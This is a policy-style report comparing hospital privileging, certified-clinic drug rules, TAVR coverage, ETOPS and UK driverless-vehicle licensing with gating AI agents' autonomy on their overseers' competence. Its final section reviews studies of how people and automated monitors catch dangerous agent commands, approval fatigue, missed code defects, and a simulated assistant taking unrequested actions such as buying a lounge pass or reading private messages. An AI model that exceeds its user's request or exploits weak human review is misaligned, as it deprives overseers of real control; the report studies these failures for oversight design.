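| October 2019 to March 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% |

CMS divides the misses by all the hospitals in the sample, including those with no serious deficiency. Among hospitals that had a serious deficiency, the accreditors missed at least one such deficiency in 88% in 2019 and 95% in the following period.

These figures overstate how much the accreditors missed. An accreditor counts as having missed a serious problem even if it caught three others, and a problem might have arisen in the weeks between the inspections. Counting individual deficiencies, accreditors missed 72 of 129 in 2019, or 56%. Many of these concerned the building, especially fire safety. If building problems are excluded, the Joint Commission missed a serious health and safety problem at 31% of 88 hospitals in 2019 and at 8% of 26 in the shorter period.

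State inspectors cited the condition on medical staff, which covers privileging, only once in 139 inspections, and the accreditor had missed that deficiency. One case is far too few to estimate an error rate. Oddly, the Joint Commission finds fault with medical staff processes in almost half its surveys, while state inspectors almost never do. The state figures cover only the most serious category of deficiency, so inspectors may treat poor evaluation of doctors as a lesser fault.

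Accreditors also have financial ties to the hospitals they inspect. CMS (2026) says that some sell consulting services to these hospitals, often just before an inspection. A rule taking effect in June 2027 will limit this consulting and require accreditors with unacceptable scores to publish an improvement plan.

The same rule phases out the repeat inspections. State inspectors will instead watch accreditors at work, which the American Hospital Association says reduces the burden on hospitals. But an accreditor's staff may be more thorough when a government inspector is watching, just as the doctors were when a camera was running. A repeat inspection that the accreditor doesn't know about in advance is a better test of its usual work.

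### Why forty operations are too few

Even if a hospital fixed all its files and recorded every complication correctly, it would struggle to spot a weak surgeon from complication counts, because most surgeons do too few operations.

Take an operation in which 5% of patients normally have a complication. A surgeon with the normal rate will have two complications in 40 cases on average, and a surgeon with double the rate will have four. Luck can easily hide a difference of two. If every patient has the same risk *p*, the chance of exactly *k* complications in 40 cases is

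C(40, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(40 − *k*),

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* patients have them. Adding up the chances for five or more complications gives the probability that a surgeon sets off an alarm at five. It is about 5% for the normal surgeon and only 37% for the surgeon with double the rate, who will escape notice nearly two times in three.

| Cases | Complications that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
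|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 14% | 58% |
| 40 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% |

The hospital can lower the threshold for an investigation to four complications and catch more weak surgeons, but it will then also investigate about one in seven normal ones. It can distinguish the two groups much better with 200 cases, but a surgeon doing Deaconess's minimum of 20 robotic operations every two years would take four years to reach 40 cases and twenty years to reach 200.

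Many alarms may also be false. If 100 surgeons each have 40 cases, and ten of them have double the normal complication rate, an alarm set at five complications will flag about four of those ten and about four of the other ninety. A surgeon under investigation is therefore roughly as likely to have had bad luck as to be unsafe. Larger differences are easier to detect. The same alarm will flag 74% of surgeons with three times the normal rate, which is about the gap that Birkmeyer and colleagues found in Michigan.

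Watching surgeons operate can reveal more per case than waiting for complications, as the Michigan videos showed. The University of Michigan suggested that hospitals could use similar ratings when granting privileges for specific procedures (Medical Xpress, 2013). However, ten expert surgeons have to watch each video, and even the shorter scoring systems take too long for routine use, according to de Burlet, Tranter-Entwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Vascular pedicle dissection time in laparoscopic colectomies as a novel marker*. They propose timing a single step of a bowel operation instead, which software might eventually do from the video. An organisation can test an AI agent's overseers more easily, by planting known errors for them to catch instead of waiting for real ones.

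### When colleagues review their rivals

A false alarm is more worrying when the people investigating it compete with the surgeon for patients or promotion. Some doctors complain of "sham peer review", in which colleagues or administrators use the process to punish someone they dislike.

*Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* (Moore, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 US surgeons about this complaint. Of those who answered each question, 64% thought the process was unfair, 57% said they now avoided complex cases, and only 6% rated it effective. One respondent wrote "Chair targets enemies", and another claimed that the highest-billing surgeons were never reported. If surgeons do turn away high-risk patients to protect themselves, their complication rates will fall, but those patients will have more trouble finding a surgeon.

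The survey is weak evidence of how common any of this is. The researchers invited surgeons from one investigator's email archive and posted the survey on LinkedIn, on a radiology website and in a WhatsApp group for spine surgeons. Some respondents passed it on to others. More than half of the respondents were neurosurgeons, and about four in five had been the subject of a report. Many questions also combined focused evaluation with anonymous complaint systems, so a surgeon angry only about anonymous complaints would be counted as a critic of both. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they used a convenience sample and could not separate malicious reports from justified ones. A survey of opinions can't establish their conclusion that these systems cause a net decline in patient care. Still, about 54% of the respondents who had never been reported also called the process unfair.

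Doctors can also be too lenient when they review colleagues. At Stanford's children's hospital, members of the old review committees were reluctant to blame people they had to keep working with, and when a case involved several specialties, each blamed the others. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital responded. Its specialty committees now review cases only to find problems in how the hospital works, such as poor communication between teams, without blaming individuals. If a case raises doubts about a doctor's competence, a separate group reviews that part, meeting at least three times and hearing the doctor's side before deciding what to do. Another process deals with bad behaviour.

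The hospital borrowed the approach from radiology, where departments used to have a second radiologist score the first one's errors. People underreported errors under that system, and the scores rarely identified a poor performer. Radiologists reported more errors after departments switched to discussing mistakes without scoring them.

Stanford's committees reviewed an average of 207 cases a year, while about ten a year went to the separate processes for competence and behaviour. So about 95% of the work concerned the system (the paper gives 99.5%, an arithmetic error). Of 142 committee members surveyed, 104 replied, and they rated the process an average of 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive. Doctors under investigation might rate it differently.

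Only two to four of the cases each year were about competence. Perhaps very few of the hospital's doctors had problems, or the committees rarely found individual fault because they no longer looked for it. Sandborg and colleagues say the hospital's safety record improved over the same period, but admit they have no data proving that the new reviews contributed.

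## Where does permission depend on the supervisor or the institution?

Ordinary privileging mostly examines the clinician who will carry out the procedure. In some other areas, a regulator or insurer also examines whoever supervises or supports the person or machine doing the work, such as the clinic that monitors a patient after a dose or the airline that maintains an aircraft. These rules are closer to tying an AI agent's autonomy to its overseer's competence, and a few have been in use for decades.

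### Procedures a hospital cannot support

Suppose a heart surgeon with an excellent record moves to a small hospital that has never offered open-heart surgery. It has no heart-lung machine and no nurses trained to look after patients afterwards. The hospital must refuse her permission to perform the surgery there. CMS guidance for hospital inspectors, dating from 2008, bars hospitals from granting privileges for procedures they do not conduct, "regardless of the individual practitioner's ability to perform them."

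The ban is narrow. If a hospital decides to start doing heart surgery, its medical staff must consider whether the hospital can support the operation, but the guidance sets no minimum for nurses, beds or equipment. The hospital also makes this judgment itself, and it has a reason to be lenient if the new operation would be profitable. Nobody appears to have counted how often hospitals refuse a privilege because they can't support the operation.

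The equivalent for the payments company would be to keep an agent out of the live customer database because the company has no working backups, even if the agent had never made a mistake.

### Trainees and their supervisors

US doctors in specialist training, known as residents, treat patients under supervision for several years. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education defines three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising doctor is in the room for the key parts of the work or, in some circumstances, watches over a live link. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is immediately available to give advice and can come to supervise directly, but isn't watching. Under oversight, the loosest level, the supervisor reviews the work afterwards and gives feedback.

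First-year residents start under direct supervision. The programme director and teaching staff then decide how much independence each resident gets. A resident might insert a tube into a large neck vein with a senior doctor alongside, and some months later do it with the same doctor down the corridor.

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch medical educator, proposed a way to make these decisions one task at a time. In *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (2005), he argued that supervisors should ask which pieces of work they can hand over to a trainee. He called these entrustable professional activities. "Good communication" is a quality of the doctor, whereas "discharging a patient after routine surgery" is an activity that a supervisor can entrust. Educators usually rate trainees on five levels for each activity:

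1. The trainee may watch but not do it.
2. The trainee may do it with a supervisor present.
3. The trainee may do it with a supervisor quickly available.
4. The trainee may do it unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise others doing it.

Trainees are entrusted with each activity separately, much like an agent's permissions, so a trainee can be at level four for one task and level two for another. On the same scale, supervising others is a step above working alone.

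*Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (Ten Cate et al., 2016) lists the supervisor among the factors that influence how much a trainee is allowed to do, along with the trainee's own qualities, the circumstances, the task and the relationship between supervisor and trainee. An inexperienced supervisor on a busy night may reasonably allow less than a confident one on a quiet afternoon. But this adjustment is informal, because the scale rates only the trainee and a resident's level is not lowered when the supervisor fails a test.

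#### What the rules ask of the supervisor

The accreditation council requires each patient to have an identifiable attending doctor with suitable credentials and privileges. Teaching staff normally need board certification in their specialty. Each year, they must work on their teaching and evaluation skills, and the programme must evaluate them, partly through confidential comments from residents. None of these requirements directly tests whether a supervisor would notice a resident about to make a mistake.

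Medicare's payment rules are more specific about the supervisor's attention. A teaching surgeon who bills for a resident's operation must be present for all its critical parts and immediately available throughout. In certain primary care clinics, residents can handle simpler visits without the teaching doctor in the room. The teaching doctor may then supervise no more than four residents at a time, must stay close enough to help immediately and must have no other responsibilities. The payments company would break a rule like this however skilled its one engineer was, because that engineer oversees the agent on top of a full workload.

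It is less clear that closer supervision prevents mistakes. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn et al., 2018) reports a randomised trial with 22 attending doctors at a Boston teaching hospital. In one arrangement, the attending doctor joined the residents' daily rounds for every patient. In the other, they saw new patients with the team but discussed existing patients with the residents later.

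In the trial, there were 91 errors per 1,000 patient-days under closer supervision and 108 under the usual arrangement, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Junior residents also spoke less on rounds when the attending doctor was there, and residents felt less autonomous. An overseer who watches more may therefore catch somewhat fewer extra mistakes than expected and hinder the work to some extent.

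### Drugs that only certified clinics may give

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a dangerous drug on condition that the manufacturer runs a safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). In stricter programmes, the manufacturer may supply the drug only to pharmacies, clinics or hospitals it has certified. A site that can't monitor the drug's effects can't get it, even if a patient there needs it and the doctor is fully licensed.

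Esketamine, sold as Spravato, is a nasal spray for depression, used especially when other treatments have failed. It is related to the anaesthetic ketamine and can make patients very drowsy, slow their breathing, or make them feel detached from their bodies and surroundings. The FDA approved the drug's safety programme, which is still in force, in March 2019. In a letter of 24 June 2026, the FDA (2026) approved the latest change, which made the programme's website easier to use.

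#### From certification to removal

A clinic first makes someone responsible for meeting the requirements. At UCR Health (2019), which runs clinics for a California university, an authorised representative enrols each clinic. The clinic agrees to train its staff, set up procedures for monitoring patients and keep treatment records. It also enrols its patients in a registry that tracks the drug's risks.

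Patients spray the drug into their noses while a healthcare provider watches. The clinic must then monitor them for at least two hours, including checking their blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter. According to Johnson & Johnson, which makes the drug, staff must then assess whether the patient is stable enough to leave. A patient who is still drowsy has to stay longer. Pharmacies may not give patients the spray to take home.

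The FDA requires audits of certified sites. Johnson & Johnson's *SPRAVATO* (2026) says the company hires the accounting firm KPMG to carry them out and collect the sites' answers to audit questionnaires. The manufacturer can require a site to correct its failings or can decertify it, which bars distributors from supplying it. The manufacturer also sends the FDA periodic assessments of whether the programme is meeting its goals.

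This arrangement closely resembles a developer applying an oversight gate to its own customers, with the same conflict of interest. Johnson & Johnson loses sales whenever it removes a clinic, and it pays the auditor. The company still has a reason to enforce the rules because the FDA has power over the drug's approval. An AI developer that set up a gate voluntarily would face no such pressure unless it came from a regulator or its customers.

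#### Whether certification works

Every US clinic that gives esketamine must follow the programme, so researchers have no uncertified clinics to compare with the certified ones. A low number of serious injuries could mean that monitoring prevents them or that they were always rare.

Evidence from other drugs is discouraging. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 programmes in a 2013 report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety*. The FDA had judged that only seven met all their goals, and nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information the FDA had requested.

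Some fast-acting fentanyl products can kill patients whose bodies are not already used to opioids, so doctors had to enrol in a programme and learn the rules before prescribing them. Most of the prescribers surveyed knew the rule about opioid tolerance, which on its own would have suggested that the programme was working. But Rollman and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*, found that between 35% and 55% of patients receiving the drugs were not used to opioids, depending on how the analysis defined tolerance.

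Auditing oversight by questionnaire can miss lapses in practice. A company can correctly report that its policy requires staff to review an agent's changes every morning, even if they skip the review most mornings.

### Medicare's conditions for replacing a heart valve

The aortic valve lets blood out of the heart, and in many older people it stiffens and narrows. Surgeons can open the chest and replace it. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), doctors instead push a folded replacement valve through a blood vessel, usually from the groin, and expand it inside the old one. Patients recover faster, but a torn vessel or a misplaced valve can require emergency surgery.

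Medicare pays for many of these procedures and sets conditions on who may do them. CMS's *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR)* (2019) required a qualified team and a qualified hospital. In June 2026, CMS proposed to loosen several conditions.

| Condition | 2019 policy | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's caseload | 50 aortic valve replacements a year, 20 of them by catheter; 300 procedures a year to open heart arteries | No minimum |
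| Operator's caseload | Minimum past experience for teams new to TAVR | 15 TAVR procedures a year |
| Who operates | A heart surgeon and a cardiologist together | One operator may work alone |
| Who examines the patient | Both, face to face | At least the operator, in person |
| Emergency support | Valve surgery and intensive care on site | Heart surgery and intensive care on site |
| Tracking results | National audited registry | Hospital's own quality process; registry not explicitly required |

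A hospital could also meet the 2019 valve minimums by averaging them over two years. A hospital new to TAVR had no cases to count, so CMS looked at related work instead. The hospital needed at least 50 open-heart operations in the previous year, at least 20 aortic valve procedures in the previous two, and the same 300 artery procedures a year. Its surgeon needed 100 open-heart operations over a career, 25 of them involving the aortic valve. A company that has never supervised an AI agent has a similar problem, and a gate could be based on the company's record of handling faulty software updates or restoring lost data.

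#### What changed in September 2026

CMS finalised a new policy on 11 September 2026. Medicare now also covers patients with severe narrowing but no symptoms, provided researchers keep collecting evidence about them, according to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026). CMS dropped the evidence requirement for patients with symptoms. Zenopa's account does not mention caseloads, so it is unclear from that account whether CMS also adopted its proposal to abolish minimum caseloads for hospitals.

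The proposal would still have required hospitals to keep heart surgery and intensive care on site, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). CMS was more willing to stop counting procedures than to let hospitals operate without a way to rescue patients. Rules for granting AI agents autonomy could likewise be flexible about reviewers' hours of experience but strict about backups and a tested way to cut off access.

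#### How much the caseload matters

Hospitals that do more transcatheter aortic-valve replacements have somewhat better results. *Procedural Volume and Outcomes for Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement* (Vemulapalli et al., 2019) covers more than 113,000 procedures at 555 US hospitals. After adjustment for patients' risk, 3.19% of patients died within 30 days at the quarter of hospitals with the lowest caseloads, compared with 2.66% at the quarter with the highest.

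Individual operators show a similar pattern. ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), three societies representing US cardiologists and heart surgeons, cite a study by Kumbhani and colleagues in a letter to CMS. The study covered more than 350,000 procedures between 2020 and 2023. Operators with fewer than 15 cases a year had slightly more deaths and complications than those with more than 37. The difference was about four to seven per 1,000 patients, depending on the outcome.

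The study found no caseload at which results suddenly improved, so a cut-off of fifteen is partly arbitrary. About a third of current operators fall below it. The societies want CMS to judge the whole hospital programme by its results rather than rely on rigid minimums for operators. Their members would lose work under a strict minimum, but the gradual pattern in the data supports their argument. Any pass mark for an AI overseer will probably be similarly arbitrary, since an organisation that catches 89% of harmful actions is hardly different from one that catches 90%.

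The societies also worry about losing the national registry. If hospitals don't have to report to it, each one can review its own results without knowing how they compare with other hospitals'. A hospital might also avoid some of the evidence requirements by mainly treating patients they don't cover. Many members share this concern about the registry. SCAI's *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* (2026) describes a members' survey in which nearly 68% wanted to keep registry reporting, although 76% wanted the 2019 policy to change. After CMS published the final policy, the three societies again stressed the importance of registries, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026).

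### A robot maker's duty to warn the hospital

A hospital cannot judge whether it can support a machine unless it knows how the machine can fail. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether the manufacturer had to give the hospital that information.

In 2008, Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci surgical robot at Harrison Medical Center in Bremerton, Washington. His surgeon had done many such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both with a proctor. This was the surgeon's first robotic operation without a proctor. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robot, had advised surgeons to choose simple cases at first and avoid obese patients, and Taylor was obese. The surgeon ran into difficulties and switched to open surgery, and Taylor suffered a torn rectum and severe complications. He died about four years later.

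Taylor's estate settled with the surgeon and the hospital but took Intuitive to trial. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon, but the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices can usually warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor is expected to pass on what matters, and Intuitive argued that its warnings to the surgeon were enough.

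The Supreme Court disagreed and ordered a new trial. Because the hospital had bought the robot, Washington's product liability law entitled it to its own warnings. The court also noted that the hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot and under what conditions. A surgeon eager to start might read the warnings differently from a committee deciding how many proctored cases to require.

The case binds only courts in Washington and depends on the wording of that state's law. It also created no test for hospitals, so a hospital could receive a clear warning from a maker and ignore it. But an oversight gate would need a similar duty to warn, because if an AI developer's warnings reach only the engineer who installs the agent, the managers who set its permissions may never see them.

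### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine if the other fails, but the crew will want to land soon. US rules therefore require airlines to keep twin-engine passenger aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed in still air, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved a longer limit. Airlines call flights beyond the 60-minute limit extended operations, or ETOPS.

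The FAA grants longer limits in steps, including 75, 90, 120, 180 and 240 minutes. Each approval covers one airline flying one combination of aircraft and engine. The airline must show that it can maintain the engines, plan fuel for a diversion, check that diversion airports are usable and train its crews. To get a limit above 240 minutes, it must have flown for two years with a limit of at least 180 minutes, including at least one year at 240 minutes with the same aircraft and engine.

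An airline can sometimes get permission without a long record. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with approval to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport because Boeing, the engine maker and the first airline had already tested it extensively. An organisation with no history with an AI agent might similarly earn a permission through demanding tests.

#### What happens when engines fail too often

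Airlines must track how often engines shut down in flight, using an average over the previous 12 months. The threshold gets stricter as the approved distance grows:

| Approved time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours that trigger a review | Equivalent to one shutdown every |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| Above 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.03 | about 33,000 hours |
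| Above 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |

(The middle threshold extends to 207 minutes over the North Pacific.)

An airline that exceeds its threshold must investigate with the FAA and report its findings and any corrective action within 30 days. It does not automatically lose its approval, which is sensible because small airlines have the same statistical problem as surgeons with few cases. If an airline flies two such aircraft for 4,000 hours a year each, their four engines run for a combined 16,000 hours, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.0625 per 1,000 hours, which exceeds even the loosest threshold.

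Regulators can also shorten the distance an airline's planes may fly from an airport. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and glided to a landing in the Azores. Everyone on board survived. Mechanics had fitted mismatched parts to an engine, which caused a fuel leak, and the crew had unknowingly fed more fuel into the leak. The airline kept flying, but Canada's regulator shortened the permitted distance for its twin-engine aircraft.

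Engines have become much more reliable since the first extended flights in the 1980s. The rules gave airlines and manufacturers a strong reason to improve them, but better engineering would have brought some of the gain anyway, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Vehicles with no responsible person on board

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between self-driving vehicles with someone ready to take over and those in which nobody on board has that responsibility. A passenger in a driverless taxi may be asleep, drunk or a child. The Act creates a licence for the company that operates these journeys.

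The licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. If a driverless taxi stops in front of an ambulance, the operator has to find out and get the taxi moved. An applicant for a licence must be of good repute, have sound finances and be competent to carry out these responsibilities. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. One company may fill both roles, but it has to qualify for each.

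This division resembles the one between an AI developer and a deploying organisation. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, draws a different policy lesson from the Act. It emphasises that a person with no real control over a vehicle should not be liable for its driving, and proposes that developers of highly autonomous AI agents likewise bear more of the liability. That seems fair to an individual user, but a deploying organisation can often choose how much control it has. If it dropped the approval step and never tested its backups, shifting all the liability to the developer would reward the organisation for poor oversight. Operator licensing avoids this by keeping someone responsible for monitoring even when nobody on board can intervene.

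The Act leaves most of the licence's details to regulations, including what an operator must do to prove its competence. It therefore does not settle how to test the overseers, which is the hardest question for an oversight gate. The licensing scheme also has no safety record yet. In June 2025, the UK government said it expected to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services beginning earlier.

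### How overseeing an AI agent differs

All these rules except the one in *Taylor* make permission depend on conditions around the person or machine doing the work. They differ in how much they require of the overseer and in how well they would apply to an AI agent.

| Precedent | Who must qualify | Who decides | Main difference from overseeing an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital support rule | The hospital | The hospital itself | A hospital's services change slowly, while an agent can gain a new tool in minutes |
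| Trainee supervision | The trainee, and to some extent the supervisor | The training programme | Trainees work at human speed and can ask for help when unsure |
| Esketamine | The clinic | The manufacturer, under FDA rules | Staff know which few side effects to look for and roughly when |
| Heart valves | The hospital and its team | Medicare, by refusing payment | Patients' complications usually become visible, but a wrong bank detail can stay hidden for months |
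| *Taylor* | Nobody; the maker must warn the hospital | A court, after an injury | The robot follows the surgeon's movements, while an agent chooses its own steps |
| Twin-engine flights | The airline, aircraft and engines | The aviation regulator | An engine's behaviour does not depend on whether anyone is testing it |
| Driverless vehicles | The operator and the self-driving company | The UK government | Driving is one kind of task, while one agent may handle payments, code and email |

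These regulators mostly use evidence about an organisation's resources and experience. Staff, equipment and past cases are easy to count, but an esketamine clinic can have a working oximeter and a nurse who doesn't look at it. Aviation comes closest to testing how people respond when something goes wrong. Pilots must regularly handle simulated engine failures in front of an examiner, who can see whether they notice the problem and what they do next.

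The strongest precedents also require a way to recover when supervision fails. Medicare requires a heart surgeon in the building, and the FAA requires an airport within reach. Recovery may matter even more for AI agents. A nurse has time to act during a two-hour observation period, but a reviewer may have only seconds, as at PocketOS, unless the company delays the agent's riskier actions.

Approvals for twin-engine flights are unusually specific, which is probably worth copying for AI agents. An airline that has flown one type of aircraft safely for years must seek a new approval when it switches to another. An AI developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the product's name and permissions stay the same. Reviewers who had learned to catch the old model's mistakes might then look for the wrong ones.

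## How well do people oversee AI agents?

Tying an agent's autonomy to its overseer's competence makes sense only if some overseers catch more harmful actions than others, and if agents do less damage under the better ones. The most useful evidence on the first point comes from experiments in which researchers plant an error and count how many people notice it. Most involve programming or medicine. The Decoder reports that programming accounted for nearly half of agent actions on Anthropic's public platform in early 2026. The doctors in the medical experiments judge an AI's advice rather than its actions, but they too have to decide when to overrule the AI.

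### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, an automated monitor handles most of these approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the monitor with people.

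Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding their review to the monitor's would have made almost no difference. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's stayed level.

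The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. With nothing to lose, they may have clicked faster than an engineer whose employer's database is at risk. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, as the doctors did when a camera recorded the colonoscopies they performed. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison.

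For an oversight gate, the bigger limitation is that each tester saw only one dangerous command. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully and would have caught every dangerous command. Or perhaps all the testers were equally inattentive, and each had a one-in-seven chance of noticing. A gate could pick out careful testers only in the first case.

### Why people stop reading prompts

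In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They seem willing to object when a question deserves thought, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design.

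Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, which engineers call approval fatigue, and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but would run whatever code the file contains.

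People oversee AI agents better when prompts are fewer and clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

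Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. They knew less about software than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those were suspect. For a second group, an AI model handled the eight actions it classified as safe and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. Participants in this group still let nearly half of the seven through.

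A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

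### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study covered millions of interactions. New Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions of experience used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between two consecutive user messages. Users in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, interrupted Claude Code at similar rates, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns.

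The two trends are consistent. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad action, so has little need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off the approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic interprets the figures as this kind of change in strategy.

The interruption rates don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because nobody planted errors in these sessions or checked whether the interruptions were justified. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Someone who gives vague instructions will also have to interrupt more. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users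 at the start.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested skill more directly in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

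Participants found and fixed 39% of the hidden defects. Those who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so one or two people could have changed the figures for those groups substantially. Still, the results suggest that the payments company should choose reviewers who understand customer records over those who have only used agents a lot.

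Participants went beyond the compulsory code checks in 65 of 71 attempts, but only about half of the attempts included a targeted test that could have exposed the defect. Rerunning the supplied billing example would not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then have been zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that revealed the defect but misread the result. When participants missed a defect, they usually didn't realize it, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

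Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found similar overconfidence among 86 Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true when a program runs. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally sure of their judgments in both cases. Adding an explanation in plain English did not help overall.

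Experience seems to matter outside the laboratory too. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Ghafoor and Bangash, 2026) examined 22,953 changes that people using coding agents had proposed to shared software projects. Changes from less experienced developers drew about 4.5 times as many comments from reviewers, and projects accepted them 31% less often. The novices apparently passed on problems that experienced developers would have fixed before submitting their changes. Some of the gap may instead arise because the novices' changes were larger and because maintainers may look harder at a newcomer's work.

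### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers in medicine have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, for much longer. Several recent experiments compare junior with senior doctors:

- Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong.
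- Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI software and once without. In half of the scans, the software had marked a healthy artery as suspicious.
- In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right about the first ten, to win their trust, and wrong about 12 of the other 40.

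| Experiment | What the doctors got right | Least experienced, before and after the AI misled them | Most experienced, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | The next step for the patient | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |
| Kim and colleagues | Calling a healthy artery certainly clear | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | The mammogram's risk category | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |

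("Before" means with correct AI advice, except in the brain-scan experiment, where it means with no AI.)

Experience helped in all three experiments, but even the most experienced mammogram readers lost almost half of their accuracy. The studies are small, and the brain-scan figures come from three doctors at each level of experience. The brain-scan software also raised the least experienced doctors' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, so they had some reason to trust it.

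Other results are mixed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found 11 studies of whether expertise changes how clinicians act on AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices, but the other seven showed no clear relationship. Some of the seven may have shown none because they counted agreement with good and bad advice together.

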